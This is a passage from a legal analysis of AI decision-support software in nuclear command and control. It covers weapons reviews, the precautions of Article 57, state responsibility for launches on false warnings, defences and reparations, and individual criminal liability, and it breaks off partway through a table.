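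The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are outside the treaty. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 arguably binds them anyway as customary law. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, and an 1868 declaration already contained a duty to review weapons. But Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The practice of states outside the treaty also gives this view little support. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises legal reviews but has not called them a customary duty. Buchan knows of no other state outside the treaty that conducts them.

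A better argument for a duty that binds all nine nuclear-armed states rests on Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which they have all joined. It requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC infers from this a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees in part. He thinks a state must check a new weapon, means or method against the law of armed conflict before fielding it, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers all of international law. States could still dispute this interpretation, and it leaves open whether decision-support software counts as a means.

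### What would a review have to test?

According to SIPRI (2026), states carry out legal reviews while buying a system, which is also when they decide how people will work with it. Buchan adds that the buyer cannot simply accept the manufacturer's or another government's opinion that the system is lawful. The lawyers will need engineers to explain the test results.

To judge how likely it is that a warning classifier's alarm is real, an officer needs to know how rare attacks are, as well as how often the classifier misses a missile and how often it raises a false alarm. In this example, where every input is invented, the classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless signal in a thousand.

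| | Ordinary year | Week of severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless signals screened | 10,000 | 200 |
| Expected false alarms | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a real attack in the period | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a given alarm is real | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 20 |

Even in the crisis, 19 alarms out of 20 would be false. For an alarm in an ordinary year to be as likely real as false, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless signal in ten million. Testing could hardly prove an error rate that low. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need 30 million error-free trials, equivalent to 3,000 years of ordinary signals. Confirmation from a second sensor makes false alarms much rarer, but only if the two sensors go wrong for different reasons. Software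 that combines their data could introduce an error that affects both.

A system's rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure. Test flights and space launches provide real data on single rockets, but testers would have to simulate a mass attack. The ICRC asks developers to record the limits of their testing and tell users if they have tested a system only in simulation.

A casualty estimator has a different shortage of data, because the only nuclear attacks on cities were those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, with weapons much smaller than many of today's. A machine-learning model would probably have to learn mostly from older computer simulations, and it could reproduce their errors about fire or fallout. Reviewers would need to know the range of uncertainty around an estimate, since a forecast of 3,000 deaths is of little use to a lawyer if the true number could easily be 40,000.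 Reviewers should also worry more about underestimates than overestimates, because underestimates can make an unlawful strike look lawful.

Both systems may fail in conditions that their training data did not cover. The ICRC warns that such data can quickly lose value once a war starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. An enemy may disguise its launchers, or a million people may leave a city and camp beside a missile base that the model treats as remote. Good test scores don't rule out such failures. Buchan notes that if engineers can't explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its success may be mostly luck.

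Reviewers also have to decide when a change to the software requires a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Assaad and Dorsey think one review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and that states may need to repeat it. Their example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began as a video analysis tool and was later used by its operators for targeting. The ICRC wants an updated review whenever a state uses a system in a new way or alters its function or effects. The stricter approach is safer for a warning classifier, because a retrained model can look identical to its users yet raise twice as many false alarms. Nobody can tell whether the change is material without running the tests again.

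Buchan says reviewers can approve a system with conditions, such as limiting it to predictable environments or requiring direct human control. For example, they might approve a casualty estimator for plans that staff prepare over several months but not for options that officers improvise during a call with the president. If no condition would make its use lawful, the state must not field the system.

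### What do the precautions require?

A system that passes a review can still be used unlawfully. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed, and that the problem was how Israel used them. Article 57 governs that use. Its five main duties are constant care, verification, choice of means, proportionality assessment, and cancellation. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists all five as binding on every state. The United States objected to the study's methods in 2006 but did not single out these rules. The customary versions are the relevant ones for a nuclear attack by Britain, France, or a state outside the treaty.

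The broadest duty requires everyone who conducts military operations to take constant care to spare civilians. For an AI system, that would include monitoring it for declining performance and making sure users know its limits. The ICRC also wants armed forces to consider designing tools specifically to protect civilians, for instance by tracking where civilians are. In nuclear planning, such a tool could alert staff when people move into an area that a plan still treats as empty.

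Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. (What is feasible with only minutes left is a separate problem.) Sari and Evans say that a commander who relies on an AI output for this has two lawful choices. The commander can use a system capable of meeting the legal standard, with good reason to believe that it does, or have staff check the output themselves, which may mean going back to the original intelligence and losing the time that the software saved. Either way, the commander must also consider any other information that is reasonably available.

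Commanders do not have to test the software themselves and may rely on experts who have. But if nobody has tested it properly, it is hard to call a president's reliance on its output reasonable. The earlier review is therefore important even for a state that denies any legal duty to conduct one.

The law doesn't say how certain a commander must be before attacking a target. Sari and Evans note that nobody agrees whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. They expect more certainty from a headquarters attacking planned targets at a time of its choosing than from soldiers caught in an ambush. Nuclear planners have had years to verify a target they chose long ago, but a mobile launcher that an AI system found an hour ago needs a fresh check.

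A false warning of attack, the most feared AI mistake, falls mainly under the law on the use of force. A state that fires at missile silos because of a false warning may still have properly verified its targets. But the error can also affect proportionality, because destroying a silo brings less military advantage if nobody was about to launch from it.

The same planners and decision-makers must choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm as far as feasible, or at least minimise it. This duty certainly covers the choice of warhead, height of explosion and aim point, though not the choice of decision-support software if Sari and Evans are right. The ICRC accepts that AI could help people compare such options. But if engineers set the software to maximise the chance of destroying a target, it may never show the president a smaller weapon or a conventional missile that would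 have been good enough. Planners would have to check for missing options well before a crisis, since the president will normally choose from their list.

Planners and decision-makers must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive. Sari and Evans accept that a commander could let software estimate how many civilians an attack would affect and then personally weigh that harm against the military advantage. The commander would still have to make sure the estimate was reliable enough and consider it alongside other information. Letting the software do the weighing as well would require "absolute confidence" in it or, at least, a clear understanding of its exact factual and legal reasoning.

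Sari and Evans test this on a fictional case from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A commander orders an urgent strike recommended by an AI system. The system has used flawed data about civilian movements and has not indicated its uncertainty or explained its reasoning, and the strike causes excessive harm. The laboratory calls the result a "tragic outcome", but Sari and Evans argue that a commander breaks the law by ordering such a strike with no good reason to trust the system, without understanding its reasoning and while ignoring other available information. An honest and reasonable mistake would not be a breach, even if it killed as many people.

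Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm will be excessive. The article does not specify who must stop it, so the duty applies to anyone with the authority and means to do so. A commander can recall a bomber, but American ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so any correction must reach the crews before they fire. If an AI system downgrades its assessment two minutes after the president gives the order, someone must be watching for the change and have a quick way to reach the crews.

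### What must the launch procedures contain?

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg turn these duties into a list for the people who write a state's nuclear procedures, in *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*. The documents should state which precautions the state accepts as legally binding, who owes the duty of constant care, and when it applies. They should also set out:

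- how staff select and verify targets;
- how they estimate civilian harm and military advantage, and how they compare the two;
- how they program target coordinates into the missile;
- whether a controller can divert and disable the warhead at any time before it explodes;
- how senior commanders' orders reach the crews of aircraft and submarines.

They think a legal annex has limited value if the rest of the procedures do not follow it. They recommend that states take every precaution in Article 57 as a matter of policy, even if the law does not require it. They also say that every state, including those outside the treaty, has a legal obligation to conduct a full review of any nuclear weapon it studies, develops or acquires. The United States rejects the claim that Article 36 is customary law, so their last point is a disputed interpretation of the law.

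The chapter does not discuss AI, but if software helps to verify targets or estimate deaths, the procedures should identify it, describe its known error rates, and specify who checks its output. This matters especially to crews. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg say that pilots and submarine commanders normally rely on their superiors to make lawful decisions, and that the procedures should assure them that lawyers have thoroughly reviewed their orders. That assurance is much weaker if the lawyers relied on an estimate they could not check.

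### Has the United States already broken these rules?

Jules Zacher, a lawyer who co-chaired the New York State Bar Association's 2023 conference *Nuclear Weapons and International Law*, argues in *The Unchecked Machine* that American policy undermines Articles 36 and 57 of Additional Protocol I and puts the United States at risk of acting illegally. According to Zacher, the Trump administration removed the Biden administration's safeguards on military AI and is allowing AI into nuclear systems without legal review. Zacher concedes that the United States never ratified the treaty but says it accepts the principles behind both articles.

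That reply is not enough for Article 36, because a state can follow a principle as policy without being legally bound by it, and the United States says explicitly that it does this. According to Buchan, even that policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate decision-support system might fall outside it. Zacher would do better to rely on the duty to ensure respect for the law, which does not depend on the treaty.

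The argument from Article 57 has a firmer legal basis, because there is a strong case that the article's main precautions are customary law, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. But the article's specific duties concern attacks, so installing untested software in peacetime does not breach them, though a commander who later relies on that software in an attack could.

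It is also hard to tell whether AI systems are reviewed before they enter nuclear command. Zacher names contractors and programmes that make conventional and nuclear operations harder to distinguish, but identifies no AI system that entered nuclear command without a review. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the lack of a published review is weak evidence that none took place. The Pentagon accepts that the ordinary law of armed conflict governs nuclear strikes, but Jacobs (2021) found in *Left of Launch* that its 1,193-page legal manual devotes fewer than three pages to nuclear weapons.

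Zacher's case is therefore stronger as a criticism of American policy than as proof of a breach. One of Zacher's proposed remedies is for Congress to make funding conditional on compliance with the law of armed conflict. If Congress included a review of every nuclear use of AI in that condition, American law would require the Pentagon to conduct those reviews, whether or not Article 36 reflects customary law.

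## When is the state responsible?

A state is responsible under international law when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. This test comes from the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law.

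Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence* that AI doesn't change the two conditions for state responsibility, attribution and breach of an obligation, but makes attribution in particular harder. That may be true of armed groups with a foreign sponsor. A nuclear strike would almost certainly come from a state's own forces, so attribution should be fairly easy, and most of the argument would be about whether the state breached an obligation.

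### Whose act is it?

The conduct of every state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's function or rank. These organs include the president, the officer who misreads a radar track and the crew that fires the missile. A launch can breach international law even if national law allows it, and a president who ignores the constitution still acts for the state.

A state is also responsible for the acts of soldiers who disobey orders. If a submarine crew got around the safeguards and fired without an order, its government would still be responsible for the launch. This rule is older than the Commission's articles. Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made each warring party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats this almost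 word for word.

In 2005 the International Court of Justice applied the rule that a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces to Ugandan soldiers who had killed and looted in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court held that whether the soldiers had disobeyed instructions was irrelevant, and it described the rule as customary. The rule therefore also binds the four nuclear-armed states that are not party to Additional Protocol I. Britain and France are bound too, despite their statements on nuclear weapons, because the rule existed before the Protocol was adopted in 1977.

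A launch prompted by a machine's error is still attributable to the state, not to the software, because people working for the state installed the system, believed its output and fired. Even if the government had delegated the launch to a machine, the launch would be attributable to the state because the government chose to delegate it.

A state has little room to argue that an accidental launch by its armed forces was not its own act. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The Indian government blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, but it never denied that the missile was its own.

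If an outside hacker launched a missile, the state that owns it would be responsible only for its own failure to prevent the launch, because the hacker is not an organ of that state. In its 1980 ruling on the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice similarly did not attribute the militants' original seizure of the embassy to Iran, but held Iran responsible for failing to protect it.

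In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command*, Crawford (2026) infers from this kind of duty that states must take steps to minimise the risk of an accidental or negligent launch. The standard is what a reasonable government would do in the same situation. If a hacker working for another government caused the launch, that government would be responsible for the launch itself.

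### Contractors

A state can rarely avoid responsibility for a launch by blaming the company that supplied a badly trained warning classifier. The engineers' work is normally private conduct, but the officers who relied on the classifier and the crew who fired were acting for the state. The government may be able to sue the company under their contract, but it cannot make the victims pursue the company instead of the state.

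The contractor's status matters more if the contractor's own conduct is the breach. For example, an employee who manages a target database might deliberately move an aim point onto a hospital. The state is responsible if its law empowered the company to exercise governmental authority and the employee was acting in that capacity, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. Choosing targets would surely count as exercising governmental authority, but maintaining the servers probably would not.

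The state is also responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have disagreed about how much control is required. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not controlled the contra rebels in Nicaragua closely enough to be responsible for all their abuses, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups whose operations a state helps to plan and supervise.

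Zigane prefers the looser test for AI, arguing that opaque algorithms make it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the International Law Commission noted that the tribunal that adopted this test was not deciding a question of state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007. Opacity is also less of an obstacle than Zigane suggests, because the stricter test concerns the state's control over people. If a contractor's employee follows detailed military instructions, the test is met even if nobody can explain the algorithm.

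In *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg advise nuclear-armed states to exercise proper control over contractors' employees as well as soldiers and officials.

### Allies

Crawford lists five NATO members whose aircraft would deliver American nuclear weapons in a war: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. If a Belgian pilot dropped an American bomb unlawfully, Belgium would be responsible, because the pilot belongs to its air force. The pilot's conduct would be attributed to the United States instead only if Belgium showed that it had placed the pilot at the disposal of the United States to exercise American governmental authority.

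The United States would probably be responsible too, since its president would have released the bomb for that attack. A state is responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act, or for directing and controlling it, if the act would be wrongful whichever of the two committed it. The victims could then claim against both countries, but could not recover more than their total loss.

An ally might instead let American forces launch a strike from its territory. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it allows another state to use its territory to commit aggression. A host that knew nothing of the mission would have a good defense to this charge.

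Sharing warning data is less likely to make an ally responsible. Suppose a Canadian officer at NORAD passes on an AI system's false alarm and the United States launches. Passing on an honest warning is not a breach in itself. Canada would be responsible for assisting the launch only if it knew the circumstances that made the launch wrongful, and the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. An officer who believes the alarm is real has neither that knowledge nor that intention.

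Zigane argues that the United States meets these conditions in its military aid to Israel, because American officials had learned of violations in Gaza from UN reports. An ally can learn from such reports what its help is being used for in a long conventional war, but it could hardly do so in the minutes before a nuclear launch.

### Does the state have to be at fault?

Fault is not one of the Commission's two conditions, so a state that claims reparation doesn't have to prove separately that anyone on the other side acted with intent or carelessness. Fault can still matter, however, because many of the obligations that a strike could breach contain a mental element or a standard of care.

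| Obligation | What amounts to a breach | Effect of an honest AI-related error |
|---|---|---|
| Do not direct attacks at civilians | The attackers aimed at civilians or civilian objects | Probably no breach if they reasonably believed the target was military |
| Verify the target | They failed to do everything feasible to check it | Breach if they skipped feasible checks |
| Proportionality | They should have expected excessive civilian harm | Breach if it was unreasonable to trust the estimate |
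| Do not commit genocide | They intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | No breach without that intention |

A state that tested its software thoroughly could therefore kill thousands of civilians by mistake without breaching any of these four rules. It would still have to pay compensation under strict liability, but strict liability for military AI is only a proposal.

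Zigane infers from the harm to civilians that Israel's use of AI in Gaza broke the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence of what the commanders knew, expected and checked.

In a nuclear case, that evidence would be in the attacking state's classified files. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A country hit by a nuclear strike could ask the court to do the same if the attacking state refused to release its software logs.

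### Can a false warning justify self-defence?

Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles, officers confirm the report, and the president fires at the supposed attacker's remote silos. It then turns out no missiles had been launched at the state. The state's only plausible justification for using force at all is self-defence.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Crawford adds that the response must be necessary to repel the attack and proportionate to that purpose. If the missiles had been real, most lawyers would accept that the state did not have to wait for them to land. Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences when a state honestly but wrongly believes that an attack has begun.

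On the strict view, there was no right of self-defence because there was no armed attack. The best support for this view is the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, and found the evidence insufficient. It also held that the requirement of necessity was "strict and objective", which left the United States no discretion in judging whether it was met.

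*Oil Platforms* does not completely settle the matter, because the Court did not have to decide what happens if a state has good reason to believe in an attack that never took place. The missile and the mine in that case were real, and the dispute was over who was responsible for them and whether the incidents amounted to an armed attack.

The more lenient view is that a state is not responsible if its mistake was honest and reasonable. Supporters can point out that leaders have to act on the information they have, and that the law of armed conflict already judges attackers on that basis. They can also cite *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar principle. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the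 three was carrying a detonator. The court held that an honest belief, held for good reasons, can justify force even if it turns out to be mistaken.

Britain still lost *McCann*, by ten votes to nine, because the majority found that the authorities had planned the operation badly and had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The case concerned the right to life, not war between states, but a court applying similar reasoning to a nuclear launch could excuse the president's belief and still hold the state responsible for the warning system that produced it.

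State practice is ambiguous. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The United States told the Security Council that the ship had acted in self-defence. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on whether the United States was responsible. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

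The strict view is the better reading of the law. A state has no right to defend itself against lawful self-defence, so if the mistaken launch were lawful, the country it hit would have no right to fight back. The Commission's articles do not support the possible reply that the launch was unlawful but the mistake excuses the launching state. They do not list mistake as an excuse, and their provision on self-defence covers only a "lawful measure of self-defence".

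The choice between the views may not matter in the likeliest cases, because the lenient view still requires the mistake to be reasonable. If a system's alarms in an ordinary year are almost always false, it is not reasonable to launch on one of them without independent confirmation. (Whether the president personally committed a crime by making this mistake is a separate question, with its own rules.)

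### Could the state plead anything else?

A government could also invoke force majeure, distress or necessity. These defences were designed for emergencies, but none fits a launch on a false warning well.

Force majeure applies if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to obey the law. A false alarm doesn't make it impossible to hold fire. The plea fits better if an electronic fault launches a missile without an order. Even then, the plea fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that connected faulty software to its missiles would have difficulty arguing that neither exception applies.

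The plea of distress covers officials who have no other reasonable way to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care. The typical case is a captain who enters foreign waters without permission to escape a storm. The rule is meant for groups such as a ship's passengers, so a president would be stretching it by claiming to have the whole population in their care. The plea is also unavailable if the act is likely to create a "comparable or greater peril", as a nuclear strike almost always would.

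A state that pleads necessity must show that breaking the rule was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must also not have contributed to the situation, and its act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A nuclear strike would almost never meet that last condition. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that it had abandoned a dam project on the Danube out of ecological necessity. The Court held that merely fearing a possible peril is not enough, so a state that launched in response to missiles that did not exist could probably not show a grave and imminent peril.

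According to the International Law Commission, the law of armed conflict already takes military necessity into account, so a state cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach of that law. None of the three pleas can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is one such norm, and the Commission thought the basic rules of the law of armed conflict should also qualify. Even if a plea succeeded, the state might still have to compensate for the material damage.

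### What would the state owe?

The responsible state must first stop the breach. A state that discovers the error while its missiles are still in the air would have to disable them if it can. Crawford suggests that it may also have a duty to warn the target country. Afterwards it may have to offer guarantees that the breach will not happen again, for instance by withdrawing the software.

A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation. The preferred form is restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, but restitution cannot undo deaths. The state must therefore pay compensation for all damage that can be valued in money. It also owes satisfaction, such as an admission of the breach or a formal apology, for harm that money cannot make good.

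The *Vincennes* settlement gives a rough idea of the amounts. It provided $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, the earlier hypothetical strike on a command post under a city, with 250,000 expected civilian deaths, would cost between $37.5 billion and $75 billion for the deaths alone. Compensation for the strike would also have to cover injuries, destroyed buildings and contaminated land. Iraq took about three decades to pay $52.4 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, mostly from oil revenue.

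Compensation could be smaller if the injured state had contributed to the damage, deliberately or through negligence. For example, if it had fed false signals into the other side's warning satellites, a court would have to take that into account.

Neighbouring countries that suffered fallout could bring their own claims. Other states could act too, because the basic rules of the law of armed conflict protect interests that all states share. They could demand that the responsible state stop the violation and compensate the victims, which would be important if the strike had destroyed the victims' own government.

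Individual survivors have a weaker position. In *Shimoda v. The State*, five of them sued the Japanese government for giving up their claims in the 1951 peace treaty. The Tokyo District Court found in 1963 that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, but the survivors lost. The judges held that individuals could not claim damages directly under international law, and that Japan had waived its own and its citizens' claims in the treaty.

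### Which court could hear the case?

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented. Some states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and some treaties give the Court jurisdiction, but usually only over disputes about that treaty. National courts are of little help, because foreign states are normally immune there. In 2012 the Court upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. The Security Council set up the system that made Iraq pay compensation, but the Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and could veto a similar system that would apply to them.

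Other governments could apply pressure, though not by force. Zigane reads the International Law Commission's articles as giving every state a right to take unilateral measures against such breaches, including cutting off arms or digital infrastructure. Governments are free to stop selling weapons even without such a right. But the Commission deliberately left open whether uninjured states may also suspend obligations they owe to the wrongdoing state, because it found too little state practice to support a rule.

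The Marshall Islands has experienced most of these limits. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. The two countries later agreed on a claims tribunal, which awarded more than $2 billion, but the United States had funded the settlement with only $150 million, and most of the awards went unpaid.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands applied to the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had breached their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. It did not ask for money. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to take part.

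On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the Marshall Islands had not made clear enough beforehand that it was accusing these particular states of a breach. The votes were nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the case against Britain, the judges split eight to eight and the President cast the deciding vote.

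A country that had suffered a nuclear strike could easily show that a dispute existed, but the International Court of Justice could hear the case only if the other side had consented to its jurisdiction. India's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes connected with armed conflict and self-defence. In February 2017 Britain excluded all disputes related to nuclear weapons from its own acceptance, unless the United States, Russia, China and France also consent and take part in the case.

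## Which people can be criminally responsible?

A state may owe compensation for an unlawful nuclear strike even if nobody committed a crime, because a conviction requires proof of what a particular person did, knew and intended. The fullest set of rules on individual criminal responsibility is the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC tries individuals, whereas the International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Most nuclear-armed states have not joined the Rome Statute, but its negotiators wanted its list of crimes to reflect customary law, so the list is a fair guide to the charges prosecutors elsewhere might bring.

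### The two likeliest charges

One likely charge is the war crime of attacking civilians. According to the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, the official guide to the definitions, prosecutors must prove that:

- the accused directed an attack;
- the object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were not taking a direct part in hostilities;
- the accused intended those civilians to be the object of the attack;
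- the attack took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it;
- the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

The crime can be committed even if nobody dies. *Genocide, Crimes against Humanity and War Crimes*, another chapter of Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's book on nuclear weapons law, explains that the object of an attack is the people whom the attacker means to kill, injure or disable. A few soldiers among them make no difference, because rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network treat a population as civilian if it is "predominantly" so. A parallel war crime covers attacks on civilian objects, such as houses.

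The other likely charge is launching an attack that causes clearly excessive harm. Besides the same two points about the armed conflict, prosecutors must prove that:

- the accused launched an attack;
- the attack would cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage, or widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated;
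- the accused knew that it would cause such harm and that the harm would be clearly excessive.

This is narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality, under which an attack is unlawful if the attacker should have expected excessive harm. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think "clearly" means a disparity so great that no reasonable decision-maker would have gone ahead. Suspecting that the harm will be excessive is not enough for criminal responsibility.

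In the earlier example of a strike on a command bunker under a city, with 250,000 expected civilian deaths, the charge of attacking civilians would fail if the president was aiming at the bunker. The charge of causing excessive harm would fit much better, provided the president had seen the estimate. However, a footnote in the *Elements of Crimes* requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive. Read literally, it would acquit a president who believed that destroying the bunker justified 250,000 deaths. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg avoid this result by letting judges infer that the accused knew the harm was excessive if the facts known to the accused made this obvious. It is less clear what should happen if the president never compared the harm with the advantage, perhaps because software had already labelled the option proportionate.

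Prosecutors have charged senior officers of a nuclear-armed state with attacking civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants on these charges for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet, over conventional missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid (*Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*, 2024). Three months later it issued warrants on the same charges for the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov (JURIST, *ICC issues arrest warrants for top Russia defense officials*, 2024). A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, a much lower standard than conviction requires.

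Other crimes are less likely to fit. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Murder as a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that furthers a policy, so a single strike that hit a city by mistake would not qualify. The Rome Statute also lists the use of poison, and a prosecutor could argue that fallout is poisonous. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg doubt that this argument reflects customary law, because the nuclear powers are unlikely to have accepted a rule that made every use of their weapons a crime.

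### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless a crime's definition provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In their 2014 judgment in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted those words as requiring virtual certainty.

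Suppose intelligence officers tell a president that there is a 30% chance that 20,000 refugees are sheltering in tunnels beside a target. Planners would have to include that risk in the proportionality assessment, and on a simple average it comes to 6,000 deaths. If the strike kills all 20,000, it may well have been unlawful, but the ICC would probably acquit the president, who did not know that the refugees were there.

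Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it negates the mental element of the crime, as it usually would for the two most likely charges. A general who believes an AI system's report that a crowded shelter is a missile store does not intend to attack civilians. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues for a stricter test, which excuses commanders only if they acted in good faith, took every feasible precaution and made an error that a reasonable officer might also have made. That is close to the test for whether an attack was lawful, but Article 32 doesn't mention reasonableness. At the ICC, the unreasonableness of a belief would matter mainly as evidence that the accused didn't hold it. For example, judges may not believe that a general trusted a system that had been wrong all week.

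The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 was unlawful but did not lead to war crimes charges. The crew of a gunship had coordinates for a building that the Taliban had seized, but the aircraft's sensors pointed them to an open field. They then targeted the hospital, which was nearby and roughly matched the building's description, and killed 42 people. The American military found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, and it disciplined 16 people. It concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital.

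A mistake about the law is normally no excuse. For example, a president who orders the destruction of a factory, knowing that it makes only civilian goods, can be convicted even if they believed that destroying civilian factories was legal.

A president who responds to a false warning by launching only at remote missile silos has probably not committed a war crime, because the silos are military objectives. The more relevant crime is aggression, which covers planning or carrying out a use of force that manifestly violates the UN Charter. Only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, which excludes launch crews and engineers. The leader must also have known the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter. A president who sincerely believed that 200 missiles were on their way did not know that there were none. The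 state could therefore be responsible for an unlawful use of force even though its leader committed no crime.

### Is recklessness enough?

A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Suppose an AI system reports 60% confidence that a convoy is carrying missile launchers, and the commander knows that if it isn't, it is carrying refugees. The commander fires, and the convoy turns out to be carrying refugees. Whether this is a crime depends on which law the court applies.

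Under Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this interpretation in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Under this interpretation, the commander who fired at the convoy could be guilty.

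At the ICC the commander would have a good defence. The court's judges at first disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. In 2007 the pre-trial judges in Lubanga's case accepted a closely related standard, under which it is enough to foresee a result and accept it. Different judges rejected that standard in 2009, and the virtual-certainty ruling of 2014 largely settled the question against recklessness. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also requires judges to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. But the article does not affect what counts as a crime under international law outside the Statute, so the ICC's position does not overrule Galić.

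The United States takes the narrower view. After the Kunduz investigation, General Joseph Votel, who then led US Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

The argument that recklessness is enough for criminal responsibility is fairly strong for attacks on civilians but weak for excessive attacks, because Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to know that the loss will be excessive. A commander who relied on an estimate of the loss that was far too low would therefore have a defence under either treaty. On paper, Russian, Chinese and North Korean officers are the most exposed to the recklessness standard, since their states joined Additional Protocol I without excluding nuclear weapons.

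### From the president to the programmers

Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists the ways a person can be responsible for a crime. Each fits some people in the nuclear chain more naturally than others.

| Person | Likeliest form of liability | What prosecutors would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state or government | Ordering the crime, or committing it through the armed forces | The leader intended to attack civilians, or knew the harm would be clearly excessive |
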